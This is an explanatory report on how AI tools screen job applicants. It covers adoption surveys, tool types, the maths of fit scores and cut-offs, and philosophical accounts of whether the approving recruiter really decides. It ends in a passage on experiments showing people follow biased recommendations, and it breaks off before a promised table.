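# Who decides when AI screens job applicants: recruiters, shortlists and responsibility

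## What happens to an application before a recruiter sees the shortlist?

AI screening tools score, rank, filter or summarise job applicants before or while a person considers them. Employers buy these tools from vendors, build their own, or improvise with a general chatbot. They use them to reduce a large number of applications to a shortlist of applicants whom the tool puts forward for a person to consider. Everyone else goes into the rejected pool and is not considered further. The recruiter is the person who reviews the tool's output, and may work in human resources, work for an outside agency, or be the manager with the vacancy.

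Employers who use AI screening tools generally say that a person still makes the decision, because a recruiter approves the shortlist, and vendors tend to agree. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a supplier of human-resources software, in California. He says that dozens of employers using its tools turned him down. According to the National Law Review, Workday answers that the employer makes the ultimate hiring decision, and Mobley replies that some rejections arrived within hours or minutes of his applying. Knowing what happens to an application before a recruiter sees the shortlist helps in judging such a dispute.

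### From job design to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), a study based on interviews with 22 American recruiters, divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering.

During job design, before any applicant has heard of the post, a hiring manager describes the work and someone turns the description into requirements. Recruiters may already use AI at this stage. One recruitment director told researchers that his team uses Google's Gemini to transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager and sort it into themes, then uses AI to draft interview questions and scoring rubrics. These early documents matter because a screening tool later compares applicants with whatever requirements it is given.

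Employers source candidates by advertising the job or by having recruiters approach likely people directly. AI tools help write the advert and place it on job boards. Applicants may also use AI to find the advert and write their applications.

Screening compares each application with the job's requirements. An employer with a screening tool usually has it screen applications before people do. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports that employers that automated recruitment tended to do so early in the process, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. Applicants who pass go on to interviews, where people ask most of the questions and software may transcribe, summarise or score the answers. Finally, a hiring manager picks someone and makes an offer.

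Most applicants are eliminated well before a recruiter sees the shortlist. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. It assesses the personality traits of everyone who meets the basic requirements. About 99% of applicants will fail to get a place whatever method the company uses, so the tool affects who is rejected but has almost no effect on how many.

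### Why there are more applications to screen

The number of applications submitted through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute, according to The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. In the same article, a human resources consultant in Utah who advertised a remote job at a technology company had 400 applications after 12 hours and more than 1,200 a few days later, when she took the advert down. Three months later she was still working through them. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a start-up founder in New York who counted 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight posts, and a Spotify manager who had 1,700 in 15 hours. These examples are for attractive technology jobs, some of them open to applicants anywhere, so they are a poor guide to what a regional hospital or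 a builder receives.

Applicants' own use of AI explains part of the rise. With a chatbot, tailoring a CV or covering letter for each further application takes less effort. Applicants may also be less likely to rule themselves out. A recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues suggested that people who read an advert properly will notice if they are not eligible and not apply, whereas AI-assisted applicants apply anyway. Fortune (2025) reports survey results from Greenhouse, a vendor of recruiting software, in which nearly half of jobseekers were submitting more applications than before. The company's Chait called this pattern an "AI doom loop", in which employers respond to volume with more filtering and applicants respond to filtering with more AI.

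The most careful evidence comes from Switzerland and is less dramatic. *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026) reports a survey of 5,787 registered jobseekers by AMOSA, a labour-market observatory run for a group of cantons. It found that 65% had used AI in their search and 34% used it regularly. After adjusting for differences between the groups, regular users were 19% more likely than non-users to have sent 13 or more applications in four weeks. They also received about 48% more interview invitations, and their extra applications explained only a small part of that, so applicants have good reason to keep using AI. However, regular users did not leave the unemployment register any sooner. Among employers who receive AI-assisted applications, only 12% reported more applications per post, while more than half said that the documents had come to look alike. For many ordinary employers, then,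 telling applications apart may be a bigger problem than handling more of them.

### How many employers use screening tools

Published figures range from under 4% of firms to 88%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked, and some from differences in who asked them.

The share of firms that use AI for any purpose sets a rough upper limit on the share that screen applicants with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share of businesses using any AI at about 35% in June 2026 among those with ten or more employees, and at 49% among those with 250 or more. The limit is not exact, because an employee may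 use a chatbot on her own initiative without her firm reporting it. The ONS also notes that surveys of senior executives produce much higher totals, 71% for UK firms.

AMOSA surveyed 663 Swiss employers at the end of 2025, a sample that it does not claim is representative. It found that 13% used AI in recruiting, mostly to write job adverts, and only 3.6% used it to screen or preselect applicants. Among large firms, nearly a quarter used AI in recruiting. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that runs a regular German survey with the ifo research institute, gives its figures as shares of the firms that already use AI in recruiting. Of these, 70% write adverts with it, 33% analyse CVs or questionnaires, 31% make a preselection and about 6% hold interviews by chatbot. Measured the same way, the Swiss figure for screening or preselection is a little over a quarter (3.6% out of 13%), so the two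 surveys roughly agree. About three in ten firms that use AI in recruiting let it sort applicants.

*Weizenbaum Discussion Paper 53*, from a German research institute, found that 18% of the establishments surveyed regularly used AI for personnel work and another 7% were piloting it. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR. SHRM also sells AI training to the profession. Because its respondents work in HR, small firms with no HR staff are probably under-represented.

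Vendors' surveys give far higher figures. Hirevue, which sells interviewing and assessment software, polled over 3,100 hiring managers, and its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) gives 43% for CV screening. MyPerfectResume, which helps people write CVs, reports in *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) that 73% of 1,000 American HR employees surveyed through an online panel said their organisations use AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, adds that 65% said AI rejects some applicants before a person has reviewed them. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026) reports 79% from a poll by Resume Genius, and RTÉ's *Nearly 8 in 10 employers using AI in recruitment* gives a similar share for Ireland from the job site IrishJobs. The National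 Law Review takes the 88% figure from the World Economic Forum and mentions no sample.

An employer who drafts adverts with a chatbot can truthfully answer yes to "do you use AI in hiring?", and both Bramwell and RTÉ show that much of the reported use is of this kind. Companies that sell to recruiters or to worried applicants also benefit from the impression that everyone uses AI. The two sorts of survey differ on employers' use of AI but nearly agree on applicants'. Hirevue reports that 71% of candidates use it for their CVs, while AMOSA's figure is 65% for job search as a whole.

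The use of AI in recruitment is rising even where it started low. CharityJob (2026), a UK job board for the charity sector, found that 30% of recruiters had ever used AI in recruitment, up from 16% a year earlier. The better evidence suggests that only a minority of firms screen applications with AI, and that large firms are more likely to do so. Large firms also receive many more applications, so the share of applications screened by AI is probably much higher than the share of firms that use it for screening.

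### The main kinds of tool

Knockout questions are the simplest form of screening. The applicant answers yes or no to questions such as whether she has the legal right to work in the country, and a wrong answer ends the application. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls these "kill questions". It does not regard the result as a decision for data protection purposes, because the software only enforces a fixed rule.

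CV-matching software gives each applicant a fit score, which is a number, grade or colour showing how well they suit the job. It extracts details such as job titles, dates, qualifications and skills from the CV, measures how closely they match the requirements in the job description, and ranks the applicants. The National Law Review describes one variant that observes an employer's existing hiring practices and adjusts its recommendations to match. Such a tool bases its recommendations on the kinds of applicants the employer favoured in the past.

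ICO staff saw employers assess applicants with games, psychometric tests, and software that scores written answers or interview transcripts. Some tools evaluated the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality types. The ICO found no employer using biometric data to detect emotions. Employers favour tests for graduate and early-career posts, where CVs contain too little to tell applicants apart.

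A recruiter can use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without a special recruiting product. The recruiter pastes in a CV and a job description and asks for a rating. One junior recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT for a percentage match and treats the answer as a helpful tip. The percentage looks like a matching tool's fit score, but the model generates it as text and doesn't necessarily use a fixed formula. The same CV may get a different figure on a second attempt.

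Agents also act on the result. An agent reads incoming applications, applies its instructions and moves some applicants to the next stage without human approval. A recruiter in the same study uses an agent that approves about 15% of candidates by itself, and she sends those candidates to interview.

Employers can use these in sequence, with knockout questions first, then a matching tool, then a test. Each step leaves fewer applicants for the next.

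### Who sets the criteria, and what the recruiter sees

Behind a fit score lie choices that people made, often some time ago. Take a simple tool that marks each applicant out of 100 on skills, experience and a test, and adds up the marks with weights:

score = (weight 1 × skills) + (weight 2 × experience) + (weight 3 × test)

Suppose Applicant A has marks of 90, 40 and 80, and Applicant B has 70, 90 and 60, where the second mark is for experience. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, A scores 77 and B scores 71. If the employer cares more about experience and sets the weights at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, A falls to 63 and B rises to 78. With a cut-off of 75, the new weights let B through instead of A, although neither applicant's marks have changed.

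People chose the three criteria, their weights and the cut-off of 75. The hiring manager may have supplied the criteria, the vendor the default weights and the recruiter the cut-off, in which case nobody has considered all three together. A tool that learns from past hiring derives its weights from data, but people still choose which data to use and what to count as success. With a language model, the weights are not written down anywhere. The recruiter controls the wording of the request and the job description, though AI may have written the description.

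A cut-off can be a fixed score or a quota. A fixed score passes every applicant above it, while a quota passes a set number or share, such as the top 50 or the top 5%, whatever their scores. Employers usually set a quota by how many applications their recruiters have time to read. Under a quota, the same applicant may pass in a quiet month and fail in a busy one.

The recruiter's screen may show little of this. Products differ, but a typical display lists applicants from the highest fit score to the lowest. Each line shows a name, a number or colour and perhaps a short summary, and the recruiter can click through to the full CV. Applicants below the cut-off may be at the bottom of the list, behind a filter or in a separate folder. The recruiter can often open that folder, but routine work doesn't require it.

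### An example: 1,000 applicants

Suppose an employer advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. The screening tool gives every applicant a fit score and marks 60 of them green. The recruiter reads those 60 applications and invites 12 people to interview. She then rejects the other 940 applicants in bulk without opening their applications.

A person has now read 6% of the applications, and a person has also, by pressing a button, rejected the 940.

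### Why wrongful rejections stay hidden

A screening tool can shortlist someone who would do the job badly or reject someone who would do it well. If it shortlists an unsuitable applicant, the recruiter may notice when reading the CV, or the interviewers may notice in conversation. If they don't, the manager will notice some months into the job. If the tool rejects a suitable applicant, the employer gets no such signal because it never sees how she would have performed. Outcomes are known only for the people the process selected, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

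In the example, the 940 might include five people who would have outperformed the eventual hire, or two hundred. The employer's records and the recruiter's experience would be the same either way. She sees 60 plausible applications and 12 decent interviews, which will tend to persuade her that the tool works.

The usual measures of success do not show whether a tool rejects good applicants, because they count only the people who got through. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had shortened hiring times, brought better performers to the final stages and improved retention. All of that could be true of a tool that discards most of the good applicants, as long as it keeps enough to fill the posts. In SHRM's survey, 56% of the HR professionals said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

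Claims that AI screening tools reject good applicants rest mostly on suspicion. FMJ's *A Third Recruiters Admit Ai Tools Is Filtering Out Top Talent* reports a survey on this worry by the job board CV-Library, but recruiters who believe that good people are going missing have usually not met those people. The ICO studied employers' processes and did not cover outcomes for applicants. To find out whether its tool rejects good applicants, an employer would have to interview, or even hire, some of the people the tool had marked for rejection, and pay for the time this takes.

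The applicant cannot supply the missing information either. She knows that she did not get an interview, but not her score, the cut-off or whether anyone opened her CV. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to explain how the employer had processed her application. The rejection email can also be the same whether she was a poor match or the tool misjudged her.

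## What would make a recruiter the real decision-maker?

The recruiter who rejects 940 people by pressing a button is responsible in at least one sense, because the rejection emails would not have gone out without her. It is less clear that she decided each of them was unsuitable for the job. An employer, a vendor and a rejected applicant may each mean something different by "responsible".

### Four senses of responsibility

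A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something she did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. The recruiter's click, the vendor's choice of default weights and the hiring manager's description of the job all help bring about the outcome, so all three are causally responsible. Causal responsibility is not enough to make someone blameworthy, since even a frozen pipe can be causally responsible for a flood.

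Role responsibility comes with a job. If the employer has put the recruiter in charge of approving the shortlist, checking it is her duty, even when she has no time to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat such an assignment as part of what human oversight means. Oversight requires more than having a person nearby, because someone has to designate and train the people who monitor an AI system and correct or stop it.

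People are morally responsible for an event when it would be fair to praise or blame them for it. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, most philosophical accounts base this on a causal link to the event, enough knowledge of the situation and some autonomy.

The conditions for legal responsibility vary from law to law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An employer may therefore be liable (legally bound to pay compensation or a penalty) for a rejection that was no individual's fault.

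A person can be responsible in some of the four senses but not others. Suppose a recruiter is on her second day, her manager wants the shortlist approved by noon, and nobody has shown her how to view the rejected applicants. She causes the rejections, and approving the list is her role. It would be harsh to blame her if a good applicant is rejected, though her employer may still be legally liable.

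The question of whether a recruiter made the decision is closest to the question of whether she is morally responsible for it, because both depend on her having some control and some knowledge. Data protection law has its own test of whether a person was meaningfully involved, which can give a different result.

### What a person needs in order to decide

Sterz and colleagues call human oversight effective when it reduces the risks of using a system. They argue that this requires the overseer to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Overseeing differs from deciding, since an auditor can oversee recruitment well without choosing anybody. However, the first three conditions are also their conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome, so those three are a reasonable test of whether the outcome was a person's own decision.

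Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the overseer's workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one. A recruiter has causal power if she can move someone from the rejected pool to the shortlist and the hiring manager will then consider that person. If her additions disappear from the list at the next update, she has no causal power, even when her job description gives her authority to make them.

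Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. The knowledge need not be perfect. A recruiter needs to know something about the applicant, which generally means reading the application, and about the tool, including what it measures and where it tends to go wrong. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output. For example, a recruiter who sees a fit score of 58 may not know that the software failed to extract two of the applicant's jobs from an unusual CV layout.

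Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of the four conditions, because being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. Competence still matters in practice. Someone who has hired nurses for ten years will see more in a nurse's CV than a generalist will, and is more likely to notice when a score makes no sense.

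Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and monotony weaken it. Sterz and colleagues describe a person whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Lack of time mainly limits a person's knowledge, but in extreme cases it also removes their power to act.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It becomes more likely when a system seems reliable, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. A screening tool will usually seem reliable to a recruiter because she never hears about the good applicants it rejects.

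Fitting intentions means that the person wants to do the job properly, which pressure to agree with the tool can undermine. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable. They also suggest that an overseer who has to file a report every time she departs from the tool's output may let errors through, because she expects to have no good explanation. Having to justify herself might instead make her more careful. Sterz and colleagues did not test these hypotheses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper that builds on the four conditions, adds that interface designers can't prevent ill intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

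Meeting these conditions is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues say a person must be effective enough for the setting, without saying how much is enough. Their conditions can show that a recruiter plainly had no control over a rejection, but they won't settle a close case.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven focus on the system. They write about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

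The tracking condition requires a decision-making system, meaning the people and the machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. We can test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. In one example, an image classifier appears to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it tracks the wrong property, the snow that happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

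Applied to a screening tool, tracking requires something like this:

- If the applicant could do the job, the tool would put her forward.
- If she could not do the job, the tool would not put her forward.

Both should hold over a reasonable range of circumstances, for instance if she had described the same experience in different words or taken an equivalent degree abroad. A tool that rewards applicants for repeating phrases from the job advert fails this test, even if many of the people it puts forward turn out to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

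The condition does not specify whose reasons matter. They may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of the person operating the system, and they may be bad reasons. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is culpable because of that control. Likewise, an employer who deliberately configures a tool to avoid older applicants controls the tool.

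The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would drive.

The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody understands both, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same thing could easily happen in recruitment. The vendor's engineers may know that their software handles career breaks badly but regard hiring as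 the employer's responsibility, while the recruiter accepts that responsibility but thinks the scores are better than they are.

This account is in some ways less demanding of employers than a rule that a person must look at every case, because control need not come at the last moment or from the person closest to the outcome. In principle, an employer's rejections could be under meaningful human control even if nobody read the applications, provided that the tool tracked the right things and somebody understood it and answered for it. That would show that people controlled the process, but not that the recruiter did.

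### The conditions applied to 1,000 applicants

The recruiter in the example made 988 rejections, counting the 940 applicants whose files she never opened and the 48 she read about but did not invite. The share of rejections in which she had read the file is therefore:

48 ÷ 988 = 4.9%, or about 5%

She is in a fairly good position to decide about the 60. She has their CVs and can invite or reject any of them. Reading the CVs takes three hours, at three minutes each. Inviting the 12 and rejecting the 48 are her decisions if she forms her own view of each applicant, but much less so if she only glances at the green mark and the software's summary. So a person considered the applicant in at most 5% of rejections.

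She probably has causal power over the 940 applicants, because she could open the folder and move someone up. But she lacks knowledge. Her only reason to reject any of them is the tool's score, and reading all their applications at the same speed would take 47 hours. Her approval is rubber-stamping, which means approving a tool's output without considering whether it is right for the applicant.

She does decide to reject the 940 as a group, since they all fall below the cut-off, much as an examination board decides that everyone below a certain mark will fail. Group decisions like this are common and can be made carefully or carelessly. But making one doesn't enable her to tell an individual applicant what was wrong with their application.

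An employer in this position can truthfully say that a person decides whom to interview, although the recruiter chose only from the 60 people the tool had already picked. It would be mostly false to say that a person decides whom to reject.

If the recruiter had read 200 applications and still invited 12 people, she would have read 188 of the 988 rejected applications, or 19%. Which applications she reads also matters. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a support tool could pick out the applicants whom the AI had obviously assessed fairly, leaving the doubtful cases to a person. The usual shortlist directs the recruiter to the highest-scoring applications, where she cannot find anyone the tool has wrongly rejected.

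### Three defences of the recruiter's decision

A recruiter, or her employer, might accept these figures and still maintain that the decision was hers.

**"I could have overridden it."** A recruiter who says this means that she could have decided against the tool's recommendation. If she really had that option, she had the power to change the outcome. But this doesn't show that she had any reason to use that power or considered using it. If she could have looked through the rejected applicants but didn't, she has not decided that they were unsuitable.

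The power to override a machine can also do harm when the person using it lacks the right information. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that there was too much water, they overrode the automatic system and shut off the emergency pumps it had started, which made the accident worse.

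The defence may even count against the recruiter. If she could easily have checked and had reason to be suspicious, for example because the shortlist included nobody from a group that had applied in large numbers, others can fairly blame her for not checking.

**"I set the criteria."** This claim is stronger because it can cover applications that nobody read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin when they explain what it means to take responsibility. She knows she is relying on a random method, so she can't blame the coin, and others will hold her accountable for the result. A recruiter who sets a knockout question about the right to work in the country has likewise decided in advance what will happen to everyone who answers no.

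The defence applies only to the extent that the recruiter set the criteria and the tool applied them as she intended. She may have set only the cut-off, or the tool may have misapplied her criteria. Suppose she asks for three years of project management, and the software rejects an applicant who "ran building sites" for five years. The applicant met the criterion, but the software misread the application, and the recruiter neither chose that error nor knew about it.

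A recruiter who sets the criteria has decided on a policy, and she should answer for that policy and its foreseeable results, including that the tool will misread some applicants. It doesn't follow that she decided to reject the particular people it misread.

A manager may sincerely say of a decision, "I take responsibility for it," and this has some value. The applicant and the courts then know whom to approach, and a person who expects to answer for a result may take more trouble over it. The statement makes the manager accountable, meaning that they have a duty to explain the decision to others and accept the consequences.

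The declaration can't give a recruiter control that she lacked at the time. In the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, taking responsibility means seeing that one's decisions have certain effects and that others may react to them morally, and having evidence for both beliefs. A recruiter who has no idea how many good applicants the tool rejects doesn't meet that condition, even if she is willing to put her name to the outcome. She also can't give the explanation that accountability requires, because if someone asks why an applicant failed, she can only repeat the score. It also matters who makes the declaration. When a head of recruitment takes responsibility for a tool that she chose and could withdraw, her declaration is backed by control over the tool, which is missing if she requires a junior recruiter to make it instead.

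### Is there anyone left to answer?

If the recruiter did not decide most of the rejections, perhaps nobody did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would produce this result. Normally, he says, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which gives her control of the machine by telling her what it will do. But if a machine changes its own behaviour in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust, so nobody is responsible for a growing class of machine actions.

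A recruiter who checks every result of a screening tool by reading all the applications gives up most of the tool's benefit, since employers buy it so that recruiters will not have to read 1,000 applications. Matthias describes the same difficulty with a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He writes that "nobody would need the machine in the first place" if every machine could have its own supervising expert, because it is meant for places with no experienced pathologist.

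The argument barely applies to knockout questions or a fixed formula, because anyone can work out in advance how they will behave. It is stronger for software that keeps adjusting itself to an employer's hiring habits, or for a language model that may give the same CV two different ratings. Even then, an employer that can't predict individual errors can still predict that errors will occur. An employer that has used a tool on 50,000 applicants knows that some of the rejections were wrong, and it chose to accept those errors.

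Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such weapons inflict harm. On his view, a superior can be morally responsible because she is in command. The equivalent in hiring would be the head of recruitment, who decides whether to use the tool, for which jobs and with what cut-off. Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that new technology creates no gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to it.

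Himmelreich's reply seems right about the policy of using a tool. It is less helpful for a single applicant, since someone can be in command of a process without knowing why she failed. Tigard's reply is harder to assess. People certainly do keep finding someone to hold responsible, but not necessarily the right person.

In most hiring, the trouble is more that many people each had a little control than that nobody had any. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals became hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and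 that this account is harder to give when the system is more complex.

In the earlier scoring example, either different weights or a lower cut-off would have let the failed applicant through, so the person who chose the weights and the person who chose the cut-off can each point to the other. That does not excuse them both, because under the definition used by Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it.

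The person best placed to act may also be someone who never works on the shortlist. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk and changes the system. An analyst with a year of scores could discover that a tool marks down foreign degrees, which a recruiter working through one day's 60 applications probably couldn't.

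Blame may still fall on the recruiter. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported human error, although the plant's managers had ignored trouble with the filters and the control room did not show the operators what they needed to know.

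Certification rules can also shift blame to the human operator. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the failure lies in how the pilot and automation work together, only the pilot can be at fault. Similarly, when a vendor describes its product as decision support, any bad decision is by definition someone else's.

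Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. Wrongful rejections attract little attention, so recruiters will usually escape blame along with everyone else. They risk being blamed when a lawsuit or a newspaper uncovers a pattern and the employer points to the person who approved the list. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and creates an illusion of control. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

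### Did recruiters decide before they had screening tools?

If recruiters who read every application with care were always rare, it would be unfair to judge AI-assisted screening against them. The consultant in Utah at least kept working through her 1,200 applications. Others in her place might have read the first 200 and stopped, or discarded everyone without a degree. They would then have rejected the applicants at the bottom of the pile without considering them, even without any software.

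Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, look at only a tiny part of the large pool they search. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied how they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. On average, they viewed 106 CVs per job, clicked on 24 and contacted 23. This is only an analogy for screening applicants, because the people in the database had not applied for the job, most would have been unsuitable, and the averages include searches that began with an AI tool's recommendations.

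A recruiter who sifts applications by hand often fails the same conditions. She has the power to choose anyone, but she has too little time and knows most applicants only superficially. Her intentions may not be fitting either. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments in which recruiters treated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name.

Tracing is probably easier without the tool. A recruiter who discards everyone without a degree knows this is her rule, can tell an applicant so, and can drop it if a colleague objects. She also knows which applications she hasn't read. A ranked list hides that gap, because every unread applicant has a number that looks like an assessment. But people are not always aware of their own reasons. A recruiter who marks down foreign names may sincerely believe she is judging experience.

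Tracking may be easier to check with software. An employer can run one CV through the tool a hundred times, varying the name or the wording, to see whether the score changes. The same test would not work on a recruiter, who would recognise the CV by the second or third attempt.

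## Do people correct a biased or mistaken recommendation?

Recruiters may follow a screening tool's recommendation even when they have the power, knowledge and time to depart from it. Researchers have tested how often this happens by asking people to judge applications with and without a recommendation. People's judgments generally shift towards the recommendation, even when it is biased or wrong. The size of the shift varies a great deal between experiments, and professionals sometimes ignore good advice as well as bad.

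### A biased tool and equally qualified applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased tool in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

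In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified. Two of them were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Hispanic or Asian. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated their race. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

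Participants did one round without a tool, then one round each with a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased tool, in random order. The researchers simulated the tools so that they could control the bias. The neutral tool recommended one white and one non-white applicant. The severely biased tool recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased tool favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, matching the average preference for white applicants that the researchers had measured in three real language models. Some participants saw this bias reversed.

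When someone picked three of four qualified applicants, Wilson and colleagues counted the choice as favouring white applicants if the person left out was not white. The table gives their estimates of how often this happened.

| Tool's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
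| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

People's choices with no tool did not differ significantly from their choices with a neutral one. With a moderately biased tool, their rate of bias did not differ significantly from the tool's. With a severely biased tool, people adopted most of its bias, but their choices were still significantly less biased than the tool's. The moderate results are less certain than the severe ones because three of the eight comparisons with no tool or a neutral tool were not significant.

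The widely repeated figure of 90% comes from the severe bias in well-paid jobs, where the tool recommended both applicants from one group and nobody else. It is the estimated probability that a participant favoured the same group as the tool, and it was about the same whichever group that was. It does not mean that people accept 90% of biased recommendations in general, and it should be compared with the 49% who favoured white applicants when there was no tool. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) attributes the figure to recruiters, but the participants were members of the public. The largest group, 39%, said they had a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people.

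Even so, the effect on applicants is large. Without a tool, each of the four qualified men had about a 25% chance of being the one left out. When the tool recommended only the two white men for a well-paid job, that risk rose to about 45% for each non-white man and fell to about 5% for each white man.

Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them, but the recommendations still affected their choices. When a severely biased tool matched a familiar stereotype, by recommending white men for well-paid jobs or non-white men for low-paid ones, these participants' choices changed by only 4% on average, compared with 49% when the tool went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish applicants, in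 which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

The researchers also examined whether taking an implicit association test helps. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, in this case racial groups and high or low status. Some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it before choosing applicants tended to make less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic applicants was about 13% higher, and for low-paid jobs their preference for Asian applicants was about 13% lower.

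None of these individual differences was statistically significant. Task order had a significant effect only in combination with job status, regardless of what the tool recommended. This is only weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased tool. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either.

### Professional recruiters with better and worse tools

The qualified applicants in that experiment were equally good, so following the tool could be unfair but could not lead anyone to choose a worse worker. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters a task with right answers. He hired them through a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability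 alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each person had done in a maths test.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no tool or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate their tool was. For the first 12 applications, they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without a tool.

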